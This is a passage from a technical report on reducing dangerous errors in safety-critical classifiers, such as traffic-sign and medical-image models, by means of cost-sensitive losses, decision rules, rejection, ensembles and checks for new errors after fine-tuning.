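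| Gradient, severity-scaled | −35 | 20 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| Gradient, expected cost | −6.2 | 11.7 | −0.5 | −4.9 |
| Narrowly right: probability | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Gradient, severity-scaled | −0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Gradient, expected cost | −9.3 | 11.8 | −0.5 | −2.0 |
| Confidently wrong: probability | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Gradient, severity-scaled | −49.95 | 49.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
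| Gradient, expected cost | −0.05 | 0.14 | −0.04 | −0.05 |

When the network is unsure and wrong, the severity-scaled loss pushes down "other" more than half as hard as "80", although the cost assigned to "80" is 50 times as high. Training on expected cost pushes down only "80" and raises both "other" and "stop", because their costs are below the current average of 20.75. This reduces harm, but it may teach the network to replace a dangerous wrong answer with a less dangerous one.

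When the network is narrowly right, M falls from 50 to 1 and the push towards the true class shrinks from 35 to 0.55. The network still gives "80" a probability of 0.40, so it could make the same error on a slightly darker picture of the sign. By contrast, the expected cost still pushes the probability of "80" down about as hard as before.

When the network is confidently wrong, the expected cost is almost flat. The wrong class, "80", has nearly all the probability, so its cost is almost equal to the average, and the other classes have too little probability to produce a large gradient. As a result, the dangerous mistake that most needs correcting barely changes the weights. The severity-scaled loss has its strongest effect in this case.

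#### Combining them

Adding the expected cost to ordinary cross-entropy avoids the weaknesses of using either alone:

L = −ln p_y + λ · Σₖ C(y, k) · pₖ

The number λ sets the weight given to the costs. With λ = 0.1, the gradient on "80" is 1.01 in the confidently wrong case, nearly all of it from cross-entropy. In the narrowly right case, it is 1.58, compared with 0.40 from cross-entropy alone. A team could strengthen the correction of confident mistakes further by using severity-scaled cross-entropy as the first term.

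Galdran and colleagues chose this combination after trying the expected cost alone. Networks trained that way to sort retinal images into five grades of disease ended up putting every image in grade 0 or grade 2, which the researchers attributed to the small number of examples in the other grades. They then added the cost term to cross-entropy, tried λ at 0, 0.1 and 1, and kept multiplying it by 10 as long as the results improved. The best value was 10. Their main score measures agreement with the correct grades and penalises errors by the square of the distance between grades. Adding the cost term raised this score from 75.8 to 77.3 out of 100 with cross-entropy, and from 74.7 to 77.4 with focal loss, a variant of cross-entropy that gives less weight to examples the network already classifies well.

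*Deep Neural Networks with Ordinal Loss for Medical Applications* (Dvora, Haba and Singer, 2026) also avoids the flat region. For each wrong class k, it replaces the term C · pₖ with −C · ln(1 − pₖ), which grows without limit as the probability assigned to a costly wrong class approaches 1. It keeps a weighted cross-entropy term for the true class. In the traffic-sign example, with costs scaled so that the largest is 1, this loss has a gradient of about 2.0 on "80" in the confidently wrong case, compared with 0.003 for the expected cost.

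Dvora and colleagues tested seven losses on 3,662 retinal images, using three networks pre-trained on everyday photographs. When underestimating the disease cost more than overestimating it, their own loss gave an average cost 7, 2 and 1 per cent lower than cross-entropy on the three networks. An earlier loss, which, like the expected cost, is linear in the probabilities, gave an average cost 12, 38 and 70 per cent higher. Removing the true-class term from their own loss raised its average cost by 13 to 15 per cent. The small gains come from one dataset and might not carry over to others, but the linear loss's poor results fit the calculation above and the experience of Galdran and colleagues.

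Focal loss cannot replace a severity matrix, because a difficult image is not necessarily a dangerous one. Kang and Mussmann found that stronger versions of focal loss made their classifiers collapse towards a single class. They attribute this to focal loss giving little weight to clear-cut images, which were the most serious to misclassify. The severity-based losses no longer reward the network for outputting true probabilities, so the team has to check calibration again after fine-tuning.

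### Learning rate, stopping and records

The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes both retraining and fine-tuning as extremely sensitive to this and other training settings. A high rate can overwrite useful features within a few steps, so teams usually choose a lower rate for a trained classifier than for a new one. For example, Sensoy, Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned trained image classifiers for 10 epochs (passes through the training data) at a rate of 0.00001 in *Risk-aware Classification via Uncertainty Quantification* (2024).

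In plain gradient descent, a severity weight of 50 has the same effect on one image as a learning rate 50 times higher, so in a batch of 32 images, a single dangerous mistake can count for more than the other 31 together. The team can divide all the weights by their average to keep the typical step the same size, and retune the learning rate whenever it changes the matrix.

The rule for when to stop fine-tuning should track dangerous misclassifications as well as the total loss. *Repairing Deep Neural Networks Based on Behavior Imitation* (2023), which corrects networks for aircraft collision avoidance, ends training once the improvement in safety has stayed stable for 10 epochs. A carmaker could stop when the rates of missed stop signs and of 30 speed-limit signs misread as 80 have stopped falling on the validation images, or earlier if false stops exceed a set limit.

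The finished candidate then needs an acceptance rule. *A Classifier That Teaches Itself* (2026) describes a document classifier that retrains itself and has an automatic gate. The gate rejects a new model if its F1 score on any class that users have listed as critical is lower than the current model's. F1 combines the share of a class that the model finds with the share of its predictions for that class that are correct. The gate also rejects a model that scores worse on a fixed set of examples never used for training. F1 is too coarse for the braking function because it mixes missed stop signs with false stops and ignores which sign the classifier predicted instead. A carmaker should apply the same kind of gate to each confusion that has a limit.

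Every attempt belongs in the record, including those that failed. The team that corrected the car-image classifier searched for suitable settings by hand, and after a long search of that kind the best candidate may owe part of its score to luck. The record should contain:

- the exact version of the source model and a checksum of its weights file
- the training, validation and test images, with the reasons for including or excluding any group
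- the layers trained, the severity matrix, λ and the form of the loss
- the optimiser, learning rate, batch size, random seeds and software versions
- the stopping and acceptance rules, with the date when the team fixed them
- the results of every run and the saved weights from intermediate epochs

Intermediate weights are useful for later corrections. *NeuRecover* (2022) uses a network's training history to correct it while avoiding new errors on images that it used to classify correctly, which is impossible if the developers kept only the final weights. The record should also state whether the task has changed. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) distinguishes retraining, which restores performance on the original task, from fine-tuning for a new task. It calls for a review of the intended use only for fine-tuning.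 For example, a sign classifier built for mapping needs that review before it is used to control braking.

### Results on medical images

The largest published reductions come from Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026), who use severity-scaled cross-entropy in *Risk-Calibrated Learning*. They divided the classes in four sets of medical images into benign and malignant. They gave a weight of 1 to confusions within either group, 5 to a benign image classified as malignant, and 20 to a malignant image classified as benign. They trained a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, ViT-B16, on each set with a learning rate of 0.0001. The table compares their loss with focal loss.

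| Images | Network | Malignant images missed: focal loss | Malignant images missed: severity-scaled | Accuracy: focal loss | Accuracy: severity-scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | ResNet-50 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| Brain | ViT-B16 | 0.20% | 0.10% | 99.0% | 98.6% |
| Breast | ResNet-50 | 2.95% | 2.36% | 53.8% | 56.0% |
| Breast | ViT-B16 | 0.89% | 0.59% | 54.8% | 47.8% |
| Prostate | ResNet-50 | 9.07% | 6.23% | 63.6% | 69.3% |
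| Prostate | ViT-B16 | 10.69% | 0.81% | 71.1% | 57.8% |
| Skin | ResNet-50 | 39.41% | 18.24% | 80.9% | 76.1% |
| Skin | ViT-B16 | 43.32% | 24.10% | 76.3% | 69.0% |

The share of missed malignant images fell in every case except the one where it was already zero, but accuracy also fell in six of the eight cases. The transformer for prostate images had the largest relative improvement, 92 per cent, but lost more than 13 percentage points of accuracy. Some of the other improvements involve very few images. The breast figures are consistent with a test set of about 340 malignant images, in which fine-tuning would have reduced the number missed from 10 to 8 for the ResNet-50 and from 3 to 2 for the transformer.

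The skin results are more substantial. With the severity-scaled loss, the ResNet-50 missed 56 malignant images instead of 121 and raised 252 false alarms instead of 176. Missing 65 fewer cancers is worth 76 more false alarms if a missed cancer is more than about 1.2 times as bad as a false alarm. The effect on overall accuracy is less clear. Adding the errors within each group gives 410 errors for focal loss and 417 for the severity-scaled loss, a difference too small to explain the reported fall of almost five points.

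The choice of baseline makes the improvement look larger. Focal loss missed 39 per cent of malignant skin images, while cross-entropy with weights for rare classes missed 26 per cent. The severity-scaled loss reduced misses by 54 per cent relative to focal loss, but by only 29 per cent relative to the weighted cross-entropy. The tables give one figure for each setting and do not report the variation between repeated runs.

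The results depended heavily on the ratio between the weights. When Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates gave both missed cancers and false alarms a weight of 10, the skin classifier still missed 33 per cent of malignant images. With weights of 20 for missed cancers and 1 for false alarms, it missed under 4 per cent but called most images malignant. A sign classifier could similarly predict "stop" too often if false stops had no extra weight. The researchers advise setting the weight for missed cases according to the severity of the disease, then adjusting the other weight on validation data until the false alarms are tolerable.

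All the networks in this study started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, so they had useful general features but had never classified tumours. The study therefore tests the loss during transfer to a new task. It doesn't show whether brief further training would remove dangerous errors from a medical classifier already in use.

### Results from continuing the training of a working model

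The clearest experiment of this kind concerns 3D object detectors, which locate each object and draw a box around it as well as classifying it. In *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) changed only the part of the loss used to train box placement. Their loss gives more weight to the parts of an object that are closer to the car, since a box that starts too far away could lead the car to brake too late. At the stronger setting, a part of a truck 8 metres away has a weight of (10/8)⁴, or about 2.4, if the truck's centre is 10 metres away.

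Two camera-based detectors, PGD and PETR, were trained for 12 epochs on the driving dataset nuScenes, then for 6 more with either the original loss or the safety-weighted one. Results were averaged over three runs of each version. Both versions had the same starting point and the same amount of extra training, so the difference between them comes from the loss, not from longer training.

Fine-tuning raised a safety-oriented score from 64.2 to 65.4 out of 100 for PGD and from 64.1 to 64.8 for PETR. The gains are small, but conventional accuracy also rose slightly. In earlier simulations, the safety-oriented score correlated more strongly with collision rates (0.93) than the usual average precision did (0.70). The extra training took 16 to 18 hours on four graphics processors.

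Liao and colleagues also added the loss to SparseDrive, a model that detects objects and plans the car's path. Its collision rate on nuScenes, averaged over ten training runs, fell from 0.111 to 0.078 per cent, while its standard detection score fell by about one point. For a sign classifier, the experiment is useful mainly as a design to copy, because placing a box more accurately does not stop the network from classifying a 30 sign as an 80.

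*A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving* (Lyssenko, Pimplikar et al., 2024), an earlier study, came closer to classification because it changed the loss for recognising pedestrians. The researchers took two detectors pre-trained on nuImages, a set of street images, and trained them on nuScenes for about 4 epochs. They gave each pedestrian a criticality κ between 0 and 1, based on how soon the car could hit the person and how far away they were. Focal loss multiplies cross-entropy by (1 − p)^γ, and the researchers changed γ from 2 to 2 − κ so that the loss for critical pedestrians shrinks less as the detector improves.

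For a fully critical pedestrian whom the detector recognises with a probability of 0.8, the multiplier rises fivefold, from 0.04 to 0.2. At a probability of 0.1, it rises only from 0.81 to 0.90. The change therefore raises the multiplier mainly for pedestrians that the detector already recognises fairly well, and adds little for those it nearly misses.

The validation data contained 159 critical pedestrians. The share detected rose from 88.1 to 90.6 per cent for one detector and from 91.8 to 95.0 per cent for the other, or about four and five more people respectively. Overall precision changed by less than one percentage point for both. The increases are encouraging, but with so few extra detections, they could partly be due to chance.

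Sensoy and colleagues separated the learning of risk from the rest of the training. Their classifier estimates the evidence for each class and combines it with a small, fixed total of prior counts. A small added part of the network learns to assign more of these counts to classes that would be less harmful if wrong. The prior hardly affects the answer when the evidence is strong, but shifts it towards the safer class when the evidence is weak. The researchers acknowledge that this does not correct a classifier that is confidently wrong.

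They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, using costs of 1 for confusions within either group and 10 or 50 for confusions between them. They first trained a small network from scratch, then froze it and trained only the added part. This gave an average misclassification cost of 2.6, compared with 11.4 for standard training and 4.9 for the method of Galdran and colleagues. Training the whole network and the added part together gave 3.1. Accuracy was between 72 and 73 per cent in all four cases. This supports freezing a network whose features are good enough. However, the network was far smaller than a modern sign classifier, and the researchers did not apply a risk matrix to the large pre-trained models they adjusted elsewhere in the paper.

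### Fine-tuning compared with full retraining

It is hard to find studies, even from 2025 and 2026, that fine-tune a working classifier with a severity-based loss and compare the result with a classifier retrained from scratch on the same data. The experiments above instead compare different losses or sets of trainable layers.

| Study | Task | Starting point | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates | Classifying tumours and lesions | ImageNet weights | Severity-scaled loss and four standard losses |
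| Dvora and colleagues | Grading retinal disease | ImageNet weights | Seven losses |
| Galdran and colleagues | Grading retinal disease | ImageNet weights | Three losses with and without a cost term |
| Kang and Mussmann | Two-class image tasks, among others | ImageNet weights for the images | Frozen and trainable features, with and without cost weights |
| Liao and colleagues | Detecting objects in 3D | The same detector after 12 epochs | Standard and safety-weighted loss for 6 more epochs |
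| Lyssenko and colleagues | Detecting pedestrians | Detectors trained on other street images | Focal loss with and without criticality |
| Sensoy and colleagues | Classifying small pictures | A small network trained from scratch | Training a small added part or the whole network |

*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* notes that retraining on the original data plus the newly found failures takes a lot of computation and can introduce new errors on any input. Fine-tuning on a smaller set takes less computation but carries a much higher risk that the network forgets what it learned earlier. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) adds that retraining is impractical when the network comes from a third party or its training data are private. A carmaker that buys its sign classifier from a supplier faces this problem.

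The carmaker can fill the gap for its own case by expanding its comparison with a network trained from scratch to four models, all trained on the same images. Two start from the map-maker's weights and two from random weights, and in each pair one uses cross-entropy and the other the severity-based loss. Comparing the models within each pair shows the effect of the loss, and comparing the pairs shows the effect of the map-maker's weights. The models trained from scratch need enough epochs to finish learning, because the short schedule that suits fine-tuning would make retraining look worse than it is. Each model also needs several runs with different random seeds, because a difference of a few missed stop signs can reverse the ranking.

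Fine-tuning may also be unnecessary. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, adapted filters for unsafe text by adding a layer that estimates when the filter is wrong and corrects it. When the incoming text changed, they updated this layer first and fine-tuned the filter only if the update failed within a fixed number of new labels. Most of the changes they tested did not require fine-tuning.

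## Reducing dangerous errors without changing the weights

A team can also leave the source model's weights alone and change only what the system does with its outputs. The network then computes the same probabilities as before, so earlier tests of those probabilities remain valid. The final answers change, so the team has to recompute the confusion matrix, but it can do so from stored outputs without running the network again. This approach also suits a carmaker whose supplier delivers the classifier as a sealed program. The main limitation is that most of these methods use only the outputs, so they can't separate two signs that receive the same probabilities.

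### Choosing the answer with the lowest expected cost

Returning the most probable class is the best policy only if all errors are equally costly. The minimum-expected-cost rule instead calculates the average cost of each possible answer k,

R(k) = Σ_y C(y, k) · p_y

and returns the answer with the lowest R. The costs are those of the severity matrix, which cost-sensitive losses use to change the weights.

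Suppose a missed stop sign has a loss of 100 and a false stop has a loss of 10, and p is the probability of a stop sign. Answering "stop" has an expected loss of 10(1 − p), and any other answer has an expected loss of 100p. "Stop" therefore has the lower expected loss when p is above 10/110, or about 0.09. The car would brake even if the network gave "priority road" a probability of 0.88 and "stop" only 0.12.

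The next table applies the carmaker's full matrix to the 30 sign and the three sets of probabilities used earlier to compare losses.

| Probabilities of 30, 80, stop, other | Cost of answering "30" | "80" | "Stop" | "Other" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.40, 0.05, 0.25 | 5.65 | 20.25 | 9.50 | 5.70 | 30 |
| 0.45, 0.40, 0.05, 0.10 | 5.50 | 27.60 | 9.50 | 5.85 | 30 |
| 0.001, 0.997, 0.001, 0.001 | 1.10 | 0.15 | 9.99 | 1.10 | 80 |

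In the first row, the most probable class is "80", a dangerous error that the rule corrects without any training. In the last row, the network gives the wrong class a high probability, and the rule has no effect.

#### Dependence on calibration

A threshold of 0.09 only makes sense if about 9 per cent of the images with that score show stop signs. Suppose the network outputs logits of 5 for "priority road" and 2 for "stop" on an image of a stop sign, with the other classes negligible. Softmax turns these into a probability of 0.05 for "stop", which is below the threshold, so the car drives on. Temperature scaling, a common way of recalibrating an overconfident network, divides all logits by a constant fitted on separate labelled images. If that constant is 2, the probability rises to 0.18 and the car brakes.

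*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for two-class problems, recalibrating the score and then applying the cost threshold gives the best decision possible from the score alone. It also shows that miscalibration causes no loss when the raw and recalibrated scores fall on the same side of the threshold, so a poor overall calibration figure is a weak guide to how much recalibration would help.

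Images with the same calibrated score can have different true probabilities. Suppose 100 images score 0.08, but half have a true probability of 0.15 and half 0.01. The score is right on average, but if it is below the braking threshold, the car ignores all 100 images, including the half it should brake for. Perez-Lebel and colleagues call this grouping loss, and changing the threshold cannot remove it. They estimated it for six pre-trained language models on 14 hate-speech datasets, and their estimate of the total avoidable loss closely tracked the benefit of fine-tuning the last layer (r² = 0.83). Accuracy and standard calibration measures predicted that benefit poorly. A carmaker could use such an estimate to decide whether recalibration is enough, although the theory would first have to be extended to more than two classes.

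The threshold also depends on how common each class is. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) gives a formula that adjusts for a change in class frequency before applying the costs. If stop signs make up 10 per cent of the calibration images but 2 per cent of signs on the road, the odds of a stop sign are about 5.4 times lower there. The network's original score must then exceed about 0.35 to justify braking, instead of 0.09. This assumes that stop signs look much the same in both settings.

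#### Results in street scenes and on X-rays

Chan, Rottmann and colleagues (2019), in *The Ethical Dilemma when (not) Setting up Cost-based Decision Rules*, applied the rule to a trained network that assigns a class to every pixel of a street scene. With a cost matrix that gave the highest costs to overlooking people, the network missed 0.2 per cent of person pixels in the area directly ahead of the car, down from 5.0 per cent. But only 41 per cent of the pixels it labelled as "person" were correct, down from 90 per cent. With a matrix that favoured the car's passengers, the network missed 30 per cent of person pixels.

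Other rules have the same drawback. *Application of Decision Rules for Handling Class Imbalance in Semantic Segmentation* (2019) compensated for the rarity of some classes and found more people, but produced many more false detections. *MetaFusion* (2019) describes the same trade-off and proposes a more controlled way of reducing missed objects.

The rule can still do better than putting the costs into training. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) trained networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays, with missed cases weighted 99 to 1. Ordinary training followed by a cost adjustment gave a lower weighted loss than weighted training, at every epoch and in all five runs. The result was similar on CIFAR images. They attribute this to heavy weighting pushing all the predicted probabilities up, which leaves the network less to gain from learning to tell the cases apart.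 The X-ray weights depended only on the true class, so a loss aimed at particular confusions might behave differently. Kang and Mussmann also found no consistent gain from cost-aware training on their real datasets.

Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues (2021) tested the rule in *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes*, measuring a mistake's severity by how far apart the two classes are in a tree of categories. The rule reduced the severity of mistakes in the top answers only slightly. They also proved that with such symmetric costs, it never overrides a class whose probability is above 0.5. The carmaker's costs are asymmetric, so its rule can override a confident answer. Karthik and colleagues also found that several networks trained to avoid severe mistakes had mostly added mild ones, and that some were badly calibrated. On one dataset, one such network had a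 calibration error of 57 per cent, against 1.6 per cent for one trained with ordinary cross-entropy.

It therefore makes sense to test the rule on the source model and then on a model fine-tuned with ordinary cross-entropy. A model fine-tuned with a severity-based loss needs recalibration before the rule is applied, or the costs may be counted twice, in the loss and again in the rule. The cost table also belongs under configuration control, because editing it changes when the car brakes.

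### Declining to answer

A classifier with a cost threshold always gives an answer. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) argues that this is risky in uncertain cases, and that a fixed threshold can't guarantee an error rate when the probabilities are poorly calibrated. A reject option lets the classifier decline to answer and hand over to a safe fallback. If handing over has a cost of 3, the classifier should do so whenever every answer has an expected cost above 3. It would reject the first two rows of the table above but not the third, where it is wrong with high confidence.

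Coverage is the share of images the classifier answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Their product is the share of all images that the classifier answers wrongly.

Scholz, Hauer and colleagues (2022), in *Improvement of Rejection for AI Safety through Loss-Based Monitoring*, tried to catch the confident mistakes as well. They trained a small network on German traffic signs and ran it on 7,840 held-out images. They marked an image as risky if the network's cross-entropy loss on it was above a limit, and trained a second network to recognise risky images. A classifier that gives the true class more than half the probability is always right, so every error has a loss of at least −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. The second network learned poorly with a limit close to that value, so they set the limit at 0.005, which marks any image where the true class received less than about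 99.5 per cent probability.

The table compares this monitor with a rule that rejects every answer whose confidence is below 0.8. The error rates among answered images are calculated from the published figures.

| | No rejection | Confidence below 0.8 | Monitoring network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images rejected | 0% | 14.8% | 44.7% |
| Correct answers, as a share of all images | 90.5% | 82.9% | 53.2% |
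| Wrong answers, as a share of all images | 9.5% | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of answered images | 9.5% | 2.7% | 3.8% |

The monitor rejected three times as many images as the simple threshold and left almost as many errors. The answers it accepted were also less reliable. However, it caught errors at every level of confidence, whereas the threshold misses any error made with a confidence above 0.8. That could justify using both, but the monitor did little to reduce confusion between speed limits, which matters most to the carmaker. It also rejected three classes completely. The classifier was weak, and Scholz and colleagues note that others had reached error rates below 1 per cent with a similar but improved network and better-prepared data. In that case, better training would have reduced errors more than either form of rejection.

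Rejection improves safety only if the fallback is safe for the images that reach it. Scholz and colleagues assume a verified "safety path" in the rest of the system. If the classifier rejects an image of a speed-limit sign, the car could use its stored map. For a possible stop sign, it could slow down and alert the driver. If it continued at the same speed, every rejected stop sign would become a missed one. The team should therefore report coverage for each important class and test the fallback on the rejected images.

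### Correcting suspect answers with a second model

Targeted Error Correction, the second-stage corrector by Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates, replaces a suspect answer instead of rejecting it. It divides the classes into two groups, such as benign and malignant, and treats confusions between the groups as dangerous. The base classifier, a ResNet-50, produces its class probabilities as usual. A first corrector model, made of many small decision trees, uses them to predict whether the answer is wrong. If it predicts an error, a second model of the same type predicts whether the error is between the groups. The system switches to the most probable class in the other group only when both predictions are positive. The two models add about 0.1 milliseconds per image.

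Dangerous errors fell by 34.1 per cent on images of skin lesions and 12.6 per cent on images of prostate tissue. On pictures of cats and dogs, confusions between the two species fell by 7.7 per cent. The two medical figures combine missed cancers with false alarms, which changed by very different amounts.

| | Skin: before | Skin: after | Prostate: before | Prostate: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
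| Malignant called benign | 67 | 70 | 136 | 115 |
| Benign called malignant | 153 | 75 | 55 | 52 |
| All dangerous errors | 220 | 145 | 191 | 167 |

On skin lesions, the corrector led to 78 fewer false alarms but three more missed cancers. That is an improvement only if a missed cancer is less than 26 times as bad as a false alarm. In separate work on training losses, the same researchers gave missed cancers four times the weight of false alarms, and by that measure the corrector helped. A team that used a ratio of 50 would reject it. On the prostate data, the corrector reduced missed cancers, but 115 of the 136 remained.

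The first corrector model is the weakest part. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.42 for skin and 0.09 for prostate. About a third of the skin answers it flagged were correct. It learned from the base model's outputs on images the base model had already been trained on. A network usually makes fewer and less typical mistakes on such images, so training the corrector on separate images might help.

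Both corrector models take only the probabilities as input, not the image. The minimum-expected-cost rule uses the same information, needs no extra trained model, and can weight missed cancers more heavily than false alarms. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates compared their error detector with a simple confidence threshold and left cost-sensitive methods for future work. A team should compare the correctors with the minimum-expected-cost rule before adding two models to its safety case. Switching groups is also harder for traffic signs, because a sign classifier has more than two kinds of response and the corrector would have to choose between them.

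### Enforcing rules on the output

Some dangerous answers can be recognised from the situation alone. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (Leino, Fromherz and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, in which networks choose between five manoeuvre advisories. If another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, "clear of conflict" must not have the highest logit. Each such rule has a condition on the input and a requirement on the order of the logits.

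An extra layer after the network enforces these rules in four steps:

1. It checks which conditions the current input meets.
2. If the output already satisfies the corresponding requirements, it passes the output on unchanged.
3. Otherwise, it searches for an order of the classes that satisfies them all. If the rules contradict each other, there is no such order and the layer declines to answer.
4. It rearranges the existing logits into the permitted order, keeping the original top class if the rules allow it.

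For example, suppose the logits are 100, 900, 300, 140 and 500, and a rule requires the first class to score above the third. The layer can return 300, 900, 140, 100 and 500, which satisfies the rule and keeps the second class as the prediction.

Leino and colleagues proved that, with the layer added, a network's output satisfies the rules for every input where the rules are compatible with each other, whatever the network's weights. By contrast, methods that repair the weights have to analyse the network itself to prove the result. Leino and colleagues also proved that the layer never makes a correct answer wrong, provided the rules always permit the correct answer. Of 45 collision-avoidance networks, 36 broke at least one rule before the layer was added, and none did afterwards. The layer took between 0.26 and 0.82 milliseconds per input, and this time did not depend on the size of the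 network.

The guarantee covers the order of the outputs, not whether the answer is correct. The rule for an approaching aircraft forbids "clear of conflict" but allows a turn in either direction, so the system can satisfy it and still turn the wrong way. The 100 per cent accuracy reported for the corrected networks measures only agreement with the original networks, which supplied the test labels. In a test on small photographs in 100 classes, the rule required the top five classes to belong to the same broad category, and the original network broke it on about 98 per cent of images. The layer removed every violation but corrected no wrong answers, because it could always satisfy the rule while keeping the original top class.

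Images cause a further problem, because the layer must be able to check each rule's condition. In the collision-avoidance system, distance and heading are available as numbers, but "the image shows a stop sign" is what the classifier is supposed to find out. A carmaker could check the condition using another source, with a rule such as "if the map shows a stop junction within 50 metres, 'stop' must score above 'priority road'". This would catch some dangerous errors but fail wherever the map is out of date.

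### Combining several models

A voting system runs several classifiers on the same image and combines their outputs. In majority voting, each model has one vote. In soft voting, the system adds the models' probabilities for each class, optionally weighting each model, and returns the class with the highest total.

Real classifiers tend to fail on the same difficult images, so majority voting among them removes fewer errors than it would if their errors were independent. In the traffic-sign experiments of Gao and colleagues, the three networks had error rates of 5.8, 2.6 and 1.9 per cent. With independent errors, majority voting would have been wrong at most 0.3 per cent of the time. It was actually wrong 2.1 per cent of the time, about seven times as often and slightly more often than the best network alone.

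Majority voting made 17 severe errors, as many as the best network. Soft voting made 14, and weighted soft voting, which favours the safer networks, made 11. When the researchers divided the test images differently, the best network made 16 severe errors and weighted soft voting made 14, so the first result probably overstates the benefit.

Gao and colleagues also tested images with small changes calculated to mislead a classifier. In one of the stronger attacks, severe errors rose to 118 for the best network, 48 for weighted soft voting and 338 for majority voting. Majority voting probably did badly partly because the system used the weakest network's answer whenever all three disagreed. A safe fallback would have been better there. Even weighted soft voting classified only 62 per cent of the altered images correctly.

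All three networks had learned from the same training images, which makes shared errors more likely. Three fine-tuned copies of one source model would probably have even more in common, including any hidden trigger. Models with different pre-training data or a different kind of sensor offer more protection, but the team then needs evidence for each model. The team should measure how often the models make the same dangerous error on the same image, rather than multiply their separate error rates.

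### Comparison with fine-tuning

These results come from different tasks, so the percentages can't be used to rank the methods. The minimum-expected-cost rule is the natural method to try first because it adds the least to the system. Fine-tuning becomes more attractive when the classifier is confident in its wrong answers or its existing outputs do not separate the signs, and it can be combined with any of the other methods.

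| Method | Reduction in dangerous errors | Added components to assure | Need for a safe fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-expected-cost rule | Missed person pixels fell from 5.0% to 0.2%, with about 13 times as many false ones (Chan and colleagues) | Cost table and recalibration | None for the rule itself, but the system must tolerate more false alarms |
| Reject option | Wrong answers of all kinds fell from 9.5% to 2.3% of images, with 14.8% rejected (Scholz and colleagues) | Confidence threshold or monitoring network | Always |
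| Targeted Error Correction | 34.1% on skin lesions, where missed cancers rose slightly, and 12.6% on prostate tissue (Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates) | Two trained models and the switching rule | None for switched answers, but useful when the correction is doubtful |
| Self-correcting layer | All violations of the stated rules, with no demonstrated gain in recognition (Leino and colleagues) | The rules, the layer and the source of each condition | Wherever rules can conflict |
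| Weighted soft voting | Severe errors fell from 17 to 11 in one test and from 16 to 14 in another (Gao and colleagues) | Two more networks, the weights and the voting rule | Only if the system rejects images on which the models disagree |
| Fine-tuning with a severity-based loss | Usually between a fifth and nine tenths, often with more false alarms or lower accuracy | No extra component in operation, but new weights that need new evidence | None for the method itself, but the remaining errors may require one |

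## Finding what the fine-tuning damaged

Fine-tuning can correct the errors it targets and cause new ones. A negative flip is an image that the source model classified correctly and the adapted model gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. The change in the error rate reflects only the difference between the numbers of negative and positive flips.

In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) updated a classifier for ImageNet photographs and counted the negative flips, which are images that the old model classified correctly and the new model got wrong. On the original classes, the error rate fell from 25.55 to 22.32 per cent, but 6.14 per cent of the images were negative flips, so the new model must have corrected the old model's errors on 9.37 per cent. The update also added new classes, which makes negative flips more likely, so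 fine-tuning with the same classes may cause fewer.

### Comparing the two models image by image

Suppose the carmaker runs the source model and the adapted model on the same 20,000 images. The source model makes 40 dangerous errors. Fine-tuning corrects 30 of them and introduces 5 new ones, so the adapted model makes 15.

| | Adapted model: dangerous error | Adapted model: no dangerous error | Total |
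|---|---|---|---|
| Source model: dangerous error | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Source model: no dangerous error | 5 | 19,955 | 19,960 |
| Total | 15 | 19,985 | 20,000 |

McNemar's test checks whether such a change could be due to chance. It uses only the 35 images on which the models differ. If both models were equally prone to dangerous errors, each of these images would be as likely to be a new error as a corrected one, like the toss of a coin. The probability of 5 or fewer new errors among 35 is

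P = Σᵢ₌₀⁵ C(35, i) / 2³⁵ = 384,168 / 34,359,738,368 ≈ 0.000011

where C(35, i) is the number of ways to choose i images from 35. Doubling this to allow for a change in either direction gives 0.000022, or about 1 in 45,000, so chance is a very poor explanation for the improvement. In this exact form, the test is the same as a sign test. It assumes that the images are independent, so the carmaker should count several pictures of one physical sign as a single case.

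The result applies to the mix of images in the test set, which may differ from the mix on the road. Suppose all 30 corrected errors were on snow-covered signs and all 5 new ones were on signs at dusk, with 2,000 test images of each. The error rate then fell by 1.5 percentage points in snow and rose by 0.25 points at dusk. If 0.5 per cent of the signs a car passes are snow-covered and 10 per cent are seen at dusk, fine-tuning removes 7.5 errors per 100,000 signs and adds 25, so the adapted model would be more dangerous on the road despite the convincing test result.

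Even when the total number of errors really falls, the 5 new ones need individual analysis. They may share a cause that will recur under the same conditions, and they may be worse than the errors they replaced. Engineers should check the labels, look for similar images that the adapted model also gets wrong, and collect more pictures of the same situation. They then have to decide whether the hazard analysis covers the new error and whether another part of the car would prevent harm.

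The team should also include images on which a harmless error became a dangerous one. Suppose the source model read a parking sign as a hotel sign, and the adapted model reads it as "stop", which makes the car brake. This image is not a negative flip, because both answers are wrong.

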